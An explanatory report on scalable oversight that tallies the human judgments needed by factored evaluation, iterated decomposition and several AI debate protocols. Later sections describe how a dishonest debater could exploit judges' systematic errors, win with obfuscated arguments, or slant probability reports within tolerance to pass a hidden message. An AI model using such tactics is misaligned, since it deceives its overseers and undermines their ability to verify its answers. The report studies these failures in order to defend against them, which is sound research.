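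In 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to evaluating them. An honest expert and a malicious one each proposed an answer, and a judge with limited access to the text had to pick the honest expert's answer by breaking the decision into subquestions. By that October, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that the method did not yet work reliably and that good strategies did not emerge by themselves. A developer should therefore expect to spend hours on instructions and practice before the labels are very useful.

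The last trial used short arguments for claims about film reviews, and each participant saw only one step, without the review or the other steps. Ought (2020) found that people who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Accuracy was higher when participants evaluated one or two levels of supporting steps. Participants still disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, even in arguments of one to five steps, so a single judgment per step would not have been enough.

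### Language models take over the splitting

Ought later gave most of the work on subtasks to language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes programs that answer questions about scientific papers by calling a language model for each subtask. A human developer decides how to divide the task at first and tests the program on papers with known answers. The developer then traces each failure to the subtask that caused it, rewrites that subtask and tries again.

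In three case studies, accuracy on papers held back for testing rose substantially:

| Task | Simple starting program | Refined program |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Reporting how well participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The developer's hours don't grow with the number of papers, since the finished program can run on any number of them. When the researchers also trained a model for a subtask, they favoured methods that needed at most a few hours of a subject expert's time. For one subtask, weaker models searched thousands of papers for relevant passages and the experts corrected what they found. Training on the corrected passages raised accuracy at selecting passages from 72% to 94%.

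This workflow needs correct answers to check against, which somebody has to produce. Splitting a task more carefully is also not always worth the time. To detect whether a trial used a placebo, Reppert and colleagues built one set of steps that followed their own reasoning and another that asked about each paragraph in turn. Almost all the improvement came from the paragraph questions, and a keyword search was nearly as accurate, at 94% compared with 98%.

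*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) also has the model split the task. A user who wants a website gives a one-line request, and the model turns it into a tree of design decisions. At each bottom node, the user picks or ranks options, or replies that they don't know or don't care. The model records the preference, revises the rest of the tree and then writes a requirements document once the decisions are done. In one example, the model offered a real user six possible goals for a university website, and the user chose three by typing only "ABD".

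With GPT-5 as the model, the resulting documents met 67% of the requirements on a checklist, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 57% to 62%. Nearly all of these users were simulated by another AI model, which gave the same answer as human annotators about 68% of the time. The human trial had one hired non-expert and ten cases. The results show that the human task can shrink to choosing from a list, but not how many minutes it takes, because Zhou and colleagues measure effort in nodes and turns. The user in the website example had to read six options before typing three letters.

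The models in the earlier studies are out of date. The generation of models in Zhou and colleagues' study replaced GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 descendant that Reppert and colleagues used most, and that generation now has successors too. Current models can process a whole novel at once, so a developer would no longer need four levels of summaries to summarise one. The human timings are much less dated because people still read novels at about the same speed as in 2021.

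### The cost of rereading context

A person starting work on a node first has to learn what it is about. In Wu and colleagues' timings, reading the passage took 2.5 of the 4 minutes spent on a single comparison. Making three comparisons after one reading cut the time per comparison by more than 40%.

Those timings probably understate how long the task takes someone who starts in the middle of a book. They come from the opening passages, which labellers usually did in one sitting, with the earlier text fresh in their minds. For a later passage, GPT-3's input had room for about 1,300 tokens of earlier summaries, twice the length of the passage. Reading all of that at the same speed would lengthen a 6.5-minute demonstration by about 5.5 minutes, to 12 minutes.

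Short turns make the problem worse. If a problem needs *W* minutes of productive work, each turn lasts *s* minutes and catching up takes *c* minutes, then

total human time = W × s / (s − c)

If people work in ten-minute turns and spend five minutes of each turn catching up, an hour of productive work takes two hours. With eight minutes of catching up, the same work takes five hours. With ten minutes, nobody gets anything done, which is what happened to the relay player with the ten-page document. Catching up also tends to take longer as notes accumulate, unless someone spends a turn tidying them.

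If each node in the 4,096-step analysis requires 2.5 minutes of reading on top of two minutes of work, the fully staffed tree of width 4 takes 410 hours instead of 182. Amplification needs less extra time because people work on far fewer nodes. The 3,000 transcripts that cover all six levels would take 625 hours instead of 500 if one person makes all five decisions in a transcript. If five different people make them, each has to read the context, which raises the total to 1,125 hours. A developer should therefore give each transcript to one person and, where possible, give that person several transcripts from the same analysis.

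### Information lost at splits

Showing people less text reduces rereading, but they may then lack something they need. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, where the model summarised a man's request for the heroine's hand as a marriage proposal. He was asking her to dance, which is clear from the chapter but not from the passage alone. They also expect trouble with mysteries, where an early detail matters only later, and with feelings that build up through hints too small to appear in any chapter summary.

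Reppert and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in their starting program, which picked one paragraph from a paper and answered from that alone. On the question of how well participants kept to a treatment, it wrongly reported 51 times that the paper had no information, and each time the chosen paragraph did not contain the answer. When the researchers supplied the right passages, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so about half of the errors came from the program's choice of paragraph.

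Correct subanswers can still combine into a wrong answer. Reppert and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which language models gave wrong answers to around 40% of the questions whose subquestions they had all answered correctly. Newer models may do better, but people who divide a task between them can make the same kind of error. In the 4,096-step analysis, step 12 might define revenue as excluding one region, and step 3,000 might compare that figure with a competitor's worldwide revenue. A person who sees only the two numbers at step 3,000 will find the arithmetic correct and approve it. Asking a second person won't help if that person sees only the same two numbers.

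Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers consult the original book when a summary looked confusing or contradictory. They expected this to reduce the build-up of errors, but it would have complicated the software and made the labellers' job harder. It would also have added hours of work. If labellers spent an extra ten minutes reading the book at one node in ten, the average time per node would rise by a minute, and a tree staffed entirely by people would take 273 hours instead of 182.

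Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how many errors it catches. A developer can test this on a sample of nodes by having one group of people judge them with only the usual input and another group judge the same nodes with the full analysis open. The difference in accuracy measures the effect of the information lost at the splits, and the difference in minutes is the extra time needed to recover it.

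## Judgments per question in a debate between ideal debaters

A decomposition tree staffed by people needs a human answer at every node. In a debate, one human judgment can settle an argument of any length if both debaters argue perfectly and the judge never makes a mistake. The debaters can identify where they disagree, and each round narrows the disagreement until a person can check what is left. Researchers have proved versions of this result for several sets of rules, which differ in how much the debaters write and how much the judge reads.

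### Halving the dispute

Irving and colleagues describe a simple way to narrow a dispute about a long calculation. One debater, the proponent, claims that the result is right, and the other, the opponent, denies it. For the 4,096-step analysis, the debate would go like this:

1. The proponent states the final result and the intermediate result after step 2,048.
2. The opponent picks the half that it claims contains an error.
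3. The proponent states the intermediate result in the middle of that half, and the opponent picks again.
4. After 12 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

Suppose the final result is wrong. The starting data are right, so the analysis must contain an error. The opponent can pick the first half if the proponent's result for step 2,048 is wrong and the second half if it is right, so the chosen half always starts with correct data and ends with an incorrect result. After 12 rounds of this, the opponent reaches a single step with correct inputs and an incorrect output. If the final result is right, an honest proponent gives the true intermediate result every time, so whichever step the opponent reaches will pass the check.

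Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with prime numbers. Suppose the proponent claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6. It has to split the claim between two ranges, so it claims 4 primes below 8, which is true, and 3 from 8 to 15, where there are only 2. The opponent picks the upper range. The proponent now claims 1 prime from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15, and the opponent picks 12 to 15. Two more rounds narrow the false claim to 14 and 15, and then to 15 alone. The judge only has to check that the counts add up in each round and that 15 is 3 times 5. For the primes below 2^64, a range of 18 billion billion numbers, the debate would take 64 rounds.

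Nobody judges the rounds in between, so *j* in the cost equation is 1. Halving also settles the first section's chain of 4,096 dependent steps in 12 rounds instead of up to 4,096.

However, each intermediate result must contain everything that later steps rely on. If the proponent's account of the analysis at step 2,048 gives the revenue but omits that step 12 excluded one region from it, a judge who later looks at the comparison in step 3,000 will find nothing wrong. If each result contains 50 figures, a debate of 12 rounds produces 600 figures, and someone or something has to check each set.

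Two further rules keep the debate on one line of argument. A debater that changes its answer halfway loses, and a debater wins by exposing one flaw, however many other points its opponent made. In competitive debating, a team loses marks for every point it leaves unanswered. Irving and colleagues expect that some judges will find the one-flaw rule unnatural. If one debater makes a moving point and a weak one, and the other refutes the weak one, the judge may still believe the moving one. Judges may need explicit instructions to apply the rule, which would add to the fixed hours, F.

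For some questions, debate needs far fewer levels than amplification. To find the best of 4,096 holiday destinations, the proponent names one, the opponent names a better one if it can, and the judge compares the two. Amplification with a tree of width 2 needs 12 levels of comparison. Irving and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears if amplification also trains its question-writer to expose mistakes in the answers.

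Other questions take more rounds of debate than one might expect. The formula for an average of 4,096 figures is simple, but a debate about it has to split the figures into smaller and smaller groups, which again takes 12 rounds. Irving and colleagues are also unsure whether narrowing works when an argument combines several kinds of evidence in a way more complex than addition. For example, if an analyst concludes that a company is in trouble from its cash flow, its staff turnover and the tone of its annual report, the argument may contain no single wrong step.

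### How far halving reaches

Irving and colleagues prove that a debate between perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. The judge can be a fast algorithm that could not solve the problem alone.

The proof starts with no debate, where the judge can answer only the questions it can work out directly. If one debater may make a statement, the judge can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. If the other debater may then reply, the judge can settle claims of the form "this move works against every reply". Each further exchange lets the judge settle claims about one more round of moves and replies, and a polynomial number of exchanges covers all of PSPACE. In Go, for example, an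 amateur who could never choose the moves can still count the score after watching two experts finish a game.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude that, in theory, the strength of the models, rather than the judge's feedback, would limit what debate can do.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier judged debates about handwritten digits. The classifier saw only a few bright pixels of each image. It identified 48.2% of digits from four randomly chosen pixels and 59.4% from six. In the debates, an honest debater argued for the correct digit and a dishonest one for a wrong digit, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won 85.2% of the time with four pixels and 88.9% with six, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine wrong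 digits beat the right one.

Most of the benefit depended on making the dishonest debater name its digit in advance. When it could adapt its claim to the pixels already revealed, the honest debater won only 59.7% of the time with four pixels and 74.4% with six. The rule against switching answers has the same effect. A debater that has committed to an answer has fewer ways to defend a lie, so the judge needs less evidence to detect it.

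The debaters were close to ideal, because they searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search. But the judge was far from ideal and made systematic errors. The dishonest debater could easily convince it that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9, probably because the rules allowed only bright pixels, so the honest debater could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. The experiment suggests that well-chosen evidence helps a judge more than random evidence, but it doesn't show how the judge's work grows with the task, because the number of pixels revealed and the size of the images were fixed.

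An informal game with people works similarly. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the photograph. One pixel is enough because a player can claim that a certain spot is green without revealing it. If the claim is false, the other player can reveal the spot and win, so not revealing it concedes the claim. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once the players knew how to play, but they report no formal results.

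### Cross-examination

Halving works only if the opponent can tell which half is wrong. In the 4,096-step analysis, the opponent can find out by redoing the steps. To debate the number of primes below 2^200, both debaters would need to know the exact count in every range, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take at least 2^100 operations, more than any real computer could perform. This limit applies to the debaters that developers can train, though not to ideal ones.

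*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore limits how much computation an honest debater may need. A debate is "doubly efficient" if the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem directly would take, and the judge does much less. The honest debater also has to win against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

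Their main protocol uses cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, had developed at OpenAI in 2019. It has four steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question and a set of instructions for answering it.
2. The proponent carries out the instructions and writes down every step.
3. The opponent names one step that it claims is wrong, and the earlier entries that this step uses.
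4. The judge reads only those entries and checks whether the step follows from them. If it does, the proponent wins. If not, the opponent wins.

An honest proponent has no wrong steps, so the opponent loses whichever step it picks. If the proponent's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, since correct steps from correct data lead to the correct answer. The opponent finds a wrong step by carrying out the instructions itself and comparing the two records. The proponent's step is wrong where the records first differ, because it can't follow from the earlier entries, which both records share.

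Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that for a computation of *T* steps, this protocol needs a constant number of human judgments, and the honest debater does work proportional to *T* log *T*. The constant is at most one because the judge checks only one step, and no human is needed if software can check that step, as it can with arithmetic. The factor of log *T* arises because recording a position among *T* steps takes about log₂ *T* bits. When a computation grows from 2^12 to 2^32 steps, about a million times longer, the honest debater's work grows about 2.8 million times and the number of human judgments stays the same.

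In training, the debaters use what they have already learned to predict how a person would answer each question along the way. Only the judge's question goes to a real person. At two minutes per check, 1,000 analyses take 33 hours of human time, compared with about 136,500 hours for direct review. After training, the debate can still run without any person, and users rely on an answer if the opponent raises no objection.

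Halving can be doubly efficient as well, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that it too needs only a constant number of human judgments. The difference is in how much material the debaters produce and the judge reads:

| Method | Steps a person checks | What else the judge reads | What the proponent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct review | 4,096 | nothing | all 4,096 steps |
| Halving | 1 | 12 complete intermediate results | 12 complete intermediate results |
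| Cross-examination | 1 | the location of the step and the entries it uses | all 4,096 steps |

The 2023 paper defines cross-examination slightly more broadly, as letting the judge and the debaters question separate copies of each debater. A developer can create such a copy by removing the earlier messages from the model's input. A copy that hasn't seen the earlier questions can't adjust its answers to fit them, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

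Competition between the debaters is essential. Well-known methods let a weak checker verify the work of a single powerful prover, but they need an exact mathematical description of what counts as correct, and nobody can write human judgment down in that form. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the main theorems behind these methods are false when the computation can ask questions of a "black box", which gives answers without revealing how it reaches them. With two competing debaters, verification can still take little work, because each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

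### The proponent has to write everything out

The saving in human time requires the proponent to write out the whole argument in steps small enough that a person could check all of them, given enough time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call this a key requirement and limitation of their results.

One example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out those with clear methodological flaws, and combine the results statistically. A human has to judge whether a flaw is clear. If the search finds 200 studies, direct review takes 200 human judgments on this point alone, while a debate takes only one, about the study that the opponent disputes. But the proponent still has to quote the passages that justify including or excluding each of the 200 studies. If it lists only the studies it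 kept, the judge has no evidence to use in checking a disputed decision.

The researcher doesn't have to supply the instructions, because the proponent can propose its own plan and argue that it is sound. The opponent can then attack that argument too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove similar guarantees for this case.

The 4,096-step analysis easily meets the condition, because its output is the steps themselves. A model that predicts bankruptcy from a company's accounts may not meet it. Even if the prediction is right and the computation is short, the computation may consist of millions of numerical operations that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether any protocol can handle computations that have no human-checkable record of reasonable length and still give the honest debater an efficient strategy.

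Writing everything out can also be too much work for the debaters, even when it is possible. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider arguments in the form of a decomposition tree, with claims in place of questions. Doubly-efficient debate needs one human judgment for such a tree, but the debaters have to work through all of it. A tree of depth 6 has 4,096 claims at the bottom if its width is 4, and about 941 billion if its width is 99. Li and colleagues consider the larger tree infeasible in most cases. Their own protocol avoids this work by requiring stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on any one subclaim.

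### Counting the bits a judge reads

The "constant number of judgments" doesn't include the work of finding the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) include that work in a measure called debate query complexity. They define it, for a yes-or-no question, as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict. The judge can use each bit to decide where to look next. The debaters can write as much as they like, since only the bits the judge reads count.

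The main bound applies to questions that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and gives one. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(*s*) + 3 bits

The proof is a version of cross-examination. The proponent argues that the circuit's output is 0, and the opponent argues that it is 1.

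1. The proponent writes down the value of every gate, which takes *s* bits.
2. The opponent writes down the number of one gate, which takes log₂(*s*) bits.
3. The judge reads that number, then the proponent's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, the opponent wins. The opponent also wins if it picked the output gate and the proponent wrote 1 there. Otherwise the proponent wins.

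If the true output is 0, an honest proponent writes down the true values. Every gate then follows from its inputs and the output gate has the value 0, so the opponent can't win. If the true output is 1 and the proponent writes 1 at the output gate, the opponent picks that gate and wins. If the proponent writes 0 there instead, some gate must fail the check, because the output would be 1 if every gate followed from its inputs. The opponent wins by picking a gate that fails.

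With one gate for each step of the analysis, 4,096 gates take 15 bits. The judge reads 12 of them only to learn which gate is in dispute, and 3 to check it. A task about a million times larger takes 35 bits, and the extra 20 are all part of the address:

| Steps | Direct review at two minutes per step | Bits for the address | Bits for the check | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 137 hours | 12 | 3 | 15 |
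| about 4.2 million | 140,000 hours | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| about 4.3 billion | 143 million hours | 32 | 3 | 35 |

A second bound depends on the circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The debaters start at the output and walk backwards. If the proponent claims that an AND gate gives 0, it must be able to point to an input that is 0, and if the opponent claims that an OR gate gives 1, it must be able to point to an input that is 1. Each choice takes one bit, and at the end the judge reads the input they have reached, so the judge reads at most one bit more than the depth. For gates in a balanced tree of 12 levels, this gives 13 bits, slightly better than 15. For a chain of 4,096 gates it gives 4,097 bits, and cross-examination needs far fewer.

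### Why fewer bits are not enough

These numbers are close to the minimum. The first place a judge looks is fixed. The second can depend on the first bit, so there are two possible second places, four possible third places, and so on. A judge who reads *q* bits can therefore look in at most 2^*q* − 1 different places, counting all possible debates. If the right answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, those places must include every one of the *n* bits. If one were missing, there would be two questions with opposite answers that differ only in that bit. The same statements by the debaters would then lead to the same verdict on both questions, so the honest debater could not be sure of winning both.

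The judge therefore needs more than log₂ *n* bits. For a question of 4,096 bits, that means at least 13, the same as the depth bound gives for a balanced tree. Checking places at random hardly lowers this number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that a judge who does so, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

Their central theorem is that the number of bits grows only in proportion to log *n* for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. A computer can solve these problems with polynomial memory if it also gets a hint of polynomial length. The hint may depend on how long the question is, but not on the question itself.

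One direction of the proof starts from the 2018 result that a debate with a fast judge can settle any PSPACE problem. That judge may have to read the entire debate, but the judge's reasoning is itself a computation, so the debaters can debate that too. After the original debate, the proponent writes out how the judge would reach a verdict, and the opponent points to one step of it. A new judge checks only that step, and reads 33 bits if the original judge's reasoning takes a billion gates. The other direction uses the count of places again. If *q* is proportional to log *n*, the judge can look in only polynomially many places, so a table of polynomial length can describe everything the judge might do, and this table serves as the hint.

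For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound of about 20 queries and an upper bound that depends on the size of the circuit needed to answer it. Their conclusion that around 20 queries are enough, however complex the problem, is therefore too simple. If the circuit has a trillion gates, the upper bound is 43 queries, which is still tiny, and the true requirement may be closer to 20. Ruling that out would be very hard, because showing that a suitable problem with *n* input bits needs log₂ *n* + 6 queries would also show that every circuit for it has at least 8*n* gates. The best result of that kind so far is about 5*n*, and improving on it is a long-standing problem in computer science.

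### Bits and human effort

The number of judgments per question, *j*, stays at 1 as the input grows. Software can read the address of the disputed step and put that step on the judge's screen, whether the address is 12 or 32 bits long, so the person checks only one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) expect human labour to grow with the logarithm of the input, which is too pessimistic for the number of judgments.

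The gate example may be far too optimistic about the effort per judgment. Comparing a gate with its two inputs takes a second or so. A step in the analysis might be the claim that a revenue figure comes from the right line of a company's accounts, and to check it the judge has to find the line and read the notes around it. The verdict counts as one bit whether it takes two minutes or two hours. Breaking each step into 1,000 gates would raise the bound only from 15 bits to 25, but it would not help, because the judge would be looking at a gate that means nothing to a person.

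The 2023 theorem is easier to convert into working time because it counts human judgments directly and includes the length of the question the person is asked as part of the judge's work. A developer can then measure how long a person takes to answer one such question, which is *t* in the cost equation.

Some narrow questions are also strange to ask a person. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof of several thousand pages in a field that the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but they disagree about whether the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the free functor's uniqueness follows from the three statements the debaters agree on. The debater that found fault with the proof can't then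 dispute one of those three, because it had to say at the start where the first mistake was. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this procedure, and ask whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand.

### When the debaters or the judge fall short

The bit counts rest on the assumption that debaters are all-powerful. The 2023 results show that limited debaters are enough when the proponent has written out the argument in full, provided they can redo the steps and predict human judgments accurately. For other arguments, the assumption matters a great deal. Li and colleagues observe that the original PSPACE result requires the opponent to work out which of the proponent's subclaims is false, which can be much harder than making up the subclaims. A proponent can exploit this gap with an obfuscated argument. If the opponent can't find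 the error, the judge still makes one judgment, but about the wrong step, and the false argument wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the count stays logarithmic when debaters have limited computing power.

The proofs also assume that the judge never errs, and a judge's errors can do more harm in a debate than in ordinary review. Suppose a person would misjudge only one of the 4,096 steps, perhaps because it looks like a well-known accounting mistake but isn't one. A reviewer who checks one step at random has a 1 in 4,096 chance of picking it. A dishonest opponent that knows the judge's weaknesses will pick it every time, and a correct analysis will lose. In slides for a conference talk on the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list this problem as future work, noting that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong. The paper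 raises the question of which computations a debate could still verify if the judge gave wrong answers on a limited set of questions.

Another difficulty with applying the PSPACE/poly theorem to human judges is that its proof has the proponent write out the judge's reasoning gate by gate, and no one knows how to describe a person's reasoning as a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for judges that are large language models, whose workings are also opaque, and ask how the number of queries changes when the debaters can't exploit the judge's structure. Li and colleagues think it implausible that researchers could ever "read the code" of human judgment, though they don't rule out that partial knowledge would allow better protocols. In practice, a developer should expect to be able to cross-examine the steps of the argument, but not the judge's reasons for accepting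 them.

Even with perfect debaters and an exact judge, the verdict covers only the claim in dispute. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically that a debater can win while choosing true or nearly true statements that serve some other purpose. They study a version of cross-examination in which the proponent reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. The proponent can adjust its reports within that tolerance to convey information about something other than the disputed claim. Each round may convey little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a long market analysis, for instance, every estimate could slightly favour one supplier without any of them being wrong enough for the opponent to win. Holland and colleagues propose an additional check for discrepancies that persist over many rounds.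 This check limits the strategy but gives the judge more to do, so the number of judgments is low partly because the judge is asked to decide so little.

All of these counts come from proofs about idealised players. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) list empirical validation first among their open problems, asking whether debates between actual language models need as few queries as the theory predicts. A useful test would be to run debates on analyses of, say, 64, 512 and 4,096 steps, each with one planted error, and have the human judge check one step in each debate. If the share of correct verdicts falls as the analyses get longer, the debaters are failing to find the errors, and one judgment per question is too few.

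## How noisy judges and fragile arguments raise the number of judgments

One judgment per question is enough if people always judge the disputed step correctly and the opponent can always find a wrong step. But real judges disagree, and a debater can build a false argument whose error nobody can find. Disagreement raises *r* in the cost equation, because the developer has to ask several people the same question. Hidden errors raise *j*, because the debaters may have to argue a question many times before a wrong step reaches the judge.

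### A debate about probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extended cross-examination to judges who don't all agree. In this version, the right answer to a question of judgment is a probability. If three quarters of qualified people would say that a study has a clear flaw, the right answer is 0.75. The proponent claims that the whole argument ends in "yes" with a probability of at least two thirds, and the debate goes through it one step at a time:

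1. The proponent states the probability that a person would say yes at this step, given the earlier entries it uses.
2. The debaters draw a random number together. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the rules add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is random as long as one of them chose at random, so neither can control it.
3. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the debate records a yes for this step. Otherwise it records a no. Later steps build on the recorded answer.
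4. The opponent may object to the stated probability. The debate then stops, and the judge collects *r* fresh human judgments on that step. The proponent wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to the probability it stated.
5. If the opponent never objects, the last recorded answer stands and no person does any work.

In the review of caffeine studies, for example, the proponent might leave out a study and state a probability of 0.75 that people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the proponent wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw.

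How close the share must be depends on a number *K*, which limits how much small shifts in people's answers can move the conclusion. If *K* is 3 and the chance of a yes shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance that the whole argument ends in yes moves by less than 3 points.

*K* can be as large as the number of steps, because shifts that are too small to notice can add up. If all 4,096 steps of the analysis have to pass, and the chance of passing each one drops from 100% to 99.98%, the chance that they all pass drops to 44%.

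The judge's tolerance therefore has to shrink as *K* grows, and in the 2023 protocol it is 1/(600*K*). Estimating a share twice as precisely takes four times as many judgments, so the number of judgments grows in proportion to *K*². Constants aside, the protocol saves judging work only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. For the 4,096-step analysis, that square root is 64.

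### Twenty million judgments or 185

The constants turn out to matter a great deal. The 2023 preprint sets the number of judgments on a disputed step at

r = 192 × (150K)² × ln 100

With *K* = 1, this is 192 × 22,500 × 4.6, or about 20 million judgments. At two minutes per judgment, settling one step would take about 663,000 hours, in an analysis that a person could review directly in 137 hours. In the caffeine example, the share of raters who see a flaw would have to be between 74.8% and 75.2%.

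Even then, the theorem guarantees the right verdict only 60% of the time. To raise this to 95%, the developer would need to run about 67 debates and take the majority verdict, and a dishonest opponent could object in every one.

The figure of 20 million judgments is a poor basis for a budget, because the constants in a proof like this only have to be large enough for the argument to work, and these have plenty of slack. The proof needs the judge's estimate to be within 1/1,200 of the true share with a probability of 98%. Under a sharper inequality that Holland and colleagues use, 3.3 million judgments are enough for that, and with 20 million the chance of a larger error is at most 2 in a trillion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also verified the theorem in Lean with different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants. The published version and the Lean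 code are the places to check an exact constant before quoting it.

Most of the remaining cost comes from the narrow tolerance. By the same inequality, estimating a share to within *u* with 95% confidence takes ln 40/(2*u*²) judgments:

| Precision of the estimate | Judgments on one step | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| within 0.1 | 185 | 6 |
| within 0.05 | 738 | 25 |
| within 0.01 | 18,445 | 615 |
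| within 1/1,200 | about 2.7 million | about 89,000 |

If a developer can accept an error of 0.1, debate takes fewer judgments than direct review once the analysis has more than 185 steps, or more than 20 million with the preprint's constant. That error is acceptable only when the conclusion is not very sensitive to errors in the stated probabilities. If every stated probability is off by 0.1, the final probability can move by up to 0.1 when *K* is 1, and by up to 0.5 when *K* is 5, which is enough to reverse the answer.

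### Repeats remove random error but not shared bias

Many steps have a right answer, and the developer only needs to find it, which takes far fewer repeats than estimating what share of people would give it. If each person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three people is right 90% of the time, a vote of five 94%, and a vote of seven 97%.

By the same arithmetic, adding judges makes the majority verdict less accurate when a step misleads most people. If only 30% of people would judge the step correctly, a majority of seven is right just 13% of the time.

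Longer analyses are more likely to contain a step that misleads most judges. If one step in a thousand does so, the chance that an analysis contains at least one is 6% for 64 steps, 40% for 512 and 98% for 4,096. A dishonest opponent needs only one such step to defeat a correct analysis.

The stochastic protocol treats the proportion of people who say yes as the truth, so it accounts for disagreement but not for a mistake that most people make. Once the majority is stable, more repeats are therefore a poor use of judging time. That time would be better spent finding out which kinds of step mislead people and rewriting the instructions for those steps, which adds to *F* instead of *r*.

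### Slanted reports within the tolerance

The judge's tolerance also determines how far a proponent can slant its reports to serve a hidden purpose, a problem Holland and colleagues study. In one of their examples, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the proponent also wants to convey whether neglected maintenance caused the damage. It could raise every probability it reports by a small amount Δ if neglect was to blame, and lower them all by Δ if it wasn't.

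Holland and colleagues prove that this hardly changes the proponent's chance of winning as long as Δ is less than a quarter of the judge's tolerance. But the information the debate reveals about the hidden point grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it levels off. Many sets of reports can win the debate, so a reward for winning gives the proponent no reason to choose the neutral set.

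For the 4,096-step analysis with *K* = 1, the judge's tolerance is 1/600 and the slant has to stay below 1/2,400. Δ² times the number of steps is then at most 0.0007, so the theorem guarantees that the leak is negligible. A developer who accepts a tolerance of 0.1 needs fewer repeated judgments but gives the debaters more room to slant what they report. If the same proportions hold, the slant can reach 0.025 and the product is about 2.6, well past the value of 1 at which the bound levels off.

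Holland and colleagues argue that rewarding the proponent for accurate probabilities is not enough in general, because a proponent that gains more from the hidden message than from the reward will give up the reward. They add a check that lets the opponent object to a drift over the last *W* steps. The judge then collects judgments on all *W* steps and tests whether the proponent's reports lean in one direction overall. An honest proponent still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a steady slant above the detectable size wins less than 1% of the time.

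With *W* = 100, the extra check detects a slant one tenth the size it would detect with *W* = 1, but it takes 200 times as many judgments, because there are 100 steps to sample and each needs twice as many samples. A developer would want to reserve the check for long debates where a hidden purpose could do real harm.

### Obfuscated arguments

In all of these protocols the opponent can tell which step is wrong. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to prevent this, the obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with prime numbers. Let *x* be the product of two random primes with hundreds of digits each. A quick calculation called the Miller-Rabin test tells both debaters that *x* is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest proponent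 can still defend the claim that *x* is prime:

1. It splits the numbers below *x* into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor (other than 1).
2. The opponent has to pick the range where this is false. It knows that there is one, but it can only guess which.
3. The proponent splits the chosen range again, and the opponent guesses again.
4. At the bottom, the judge checks whether one particular number divides *x*. It almost certainly doesn't, so the proponent wins.

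Repeating the last step more times would not help, because the judge's verdict on that number is correct. Repeating the whole debate helps only if the opponent eventually guesses right. If one of a tree's 4,096 bottom claims is false, a guessing opponent reaches it in 1 debate out of 4,096 on average.

In this example, the judge could ask for the Miller-Rabin test and ignore the ranges. Most questions have no such shortcut. An experienced analyst may be confident that a forecast is wrong because similar forecasts usually are, yet be unable to say which of its assumptions failed.

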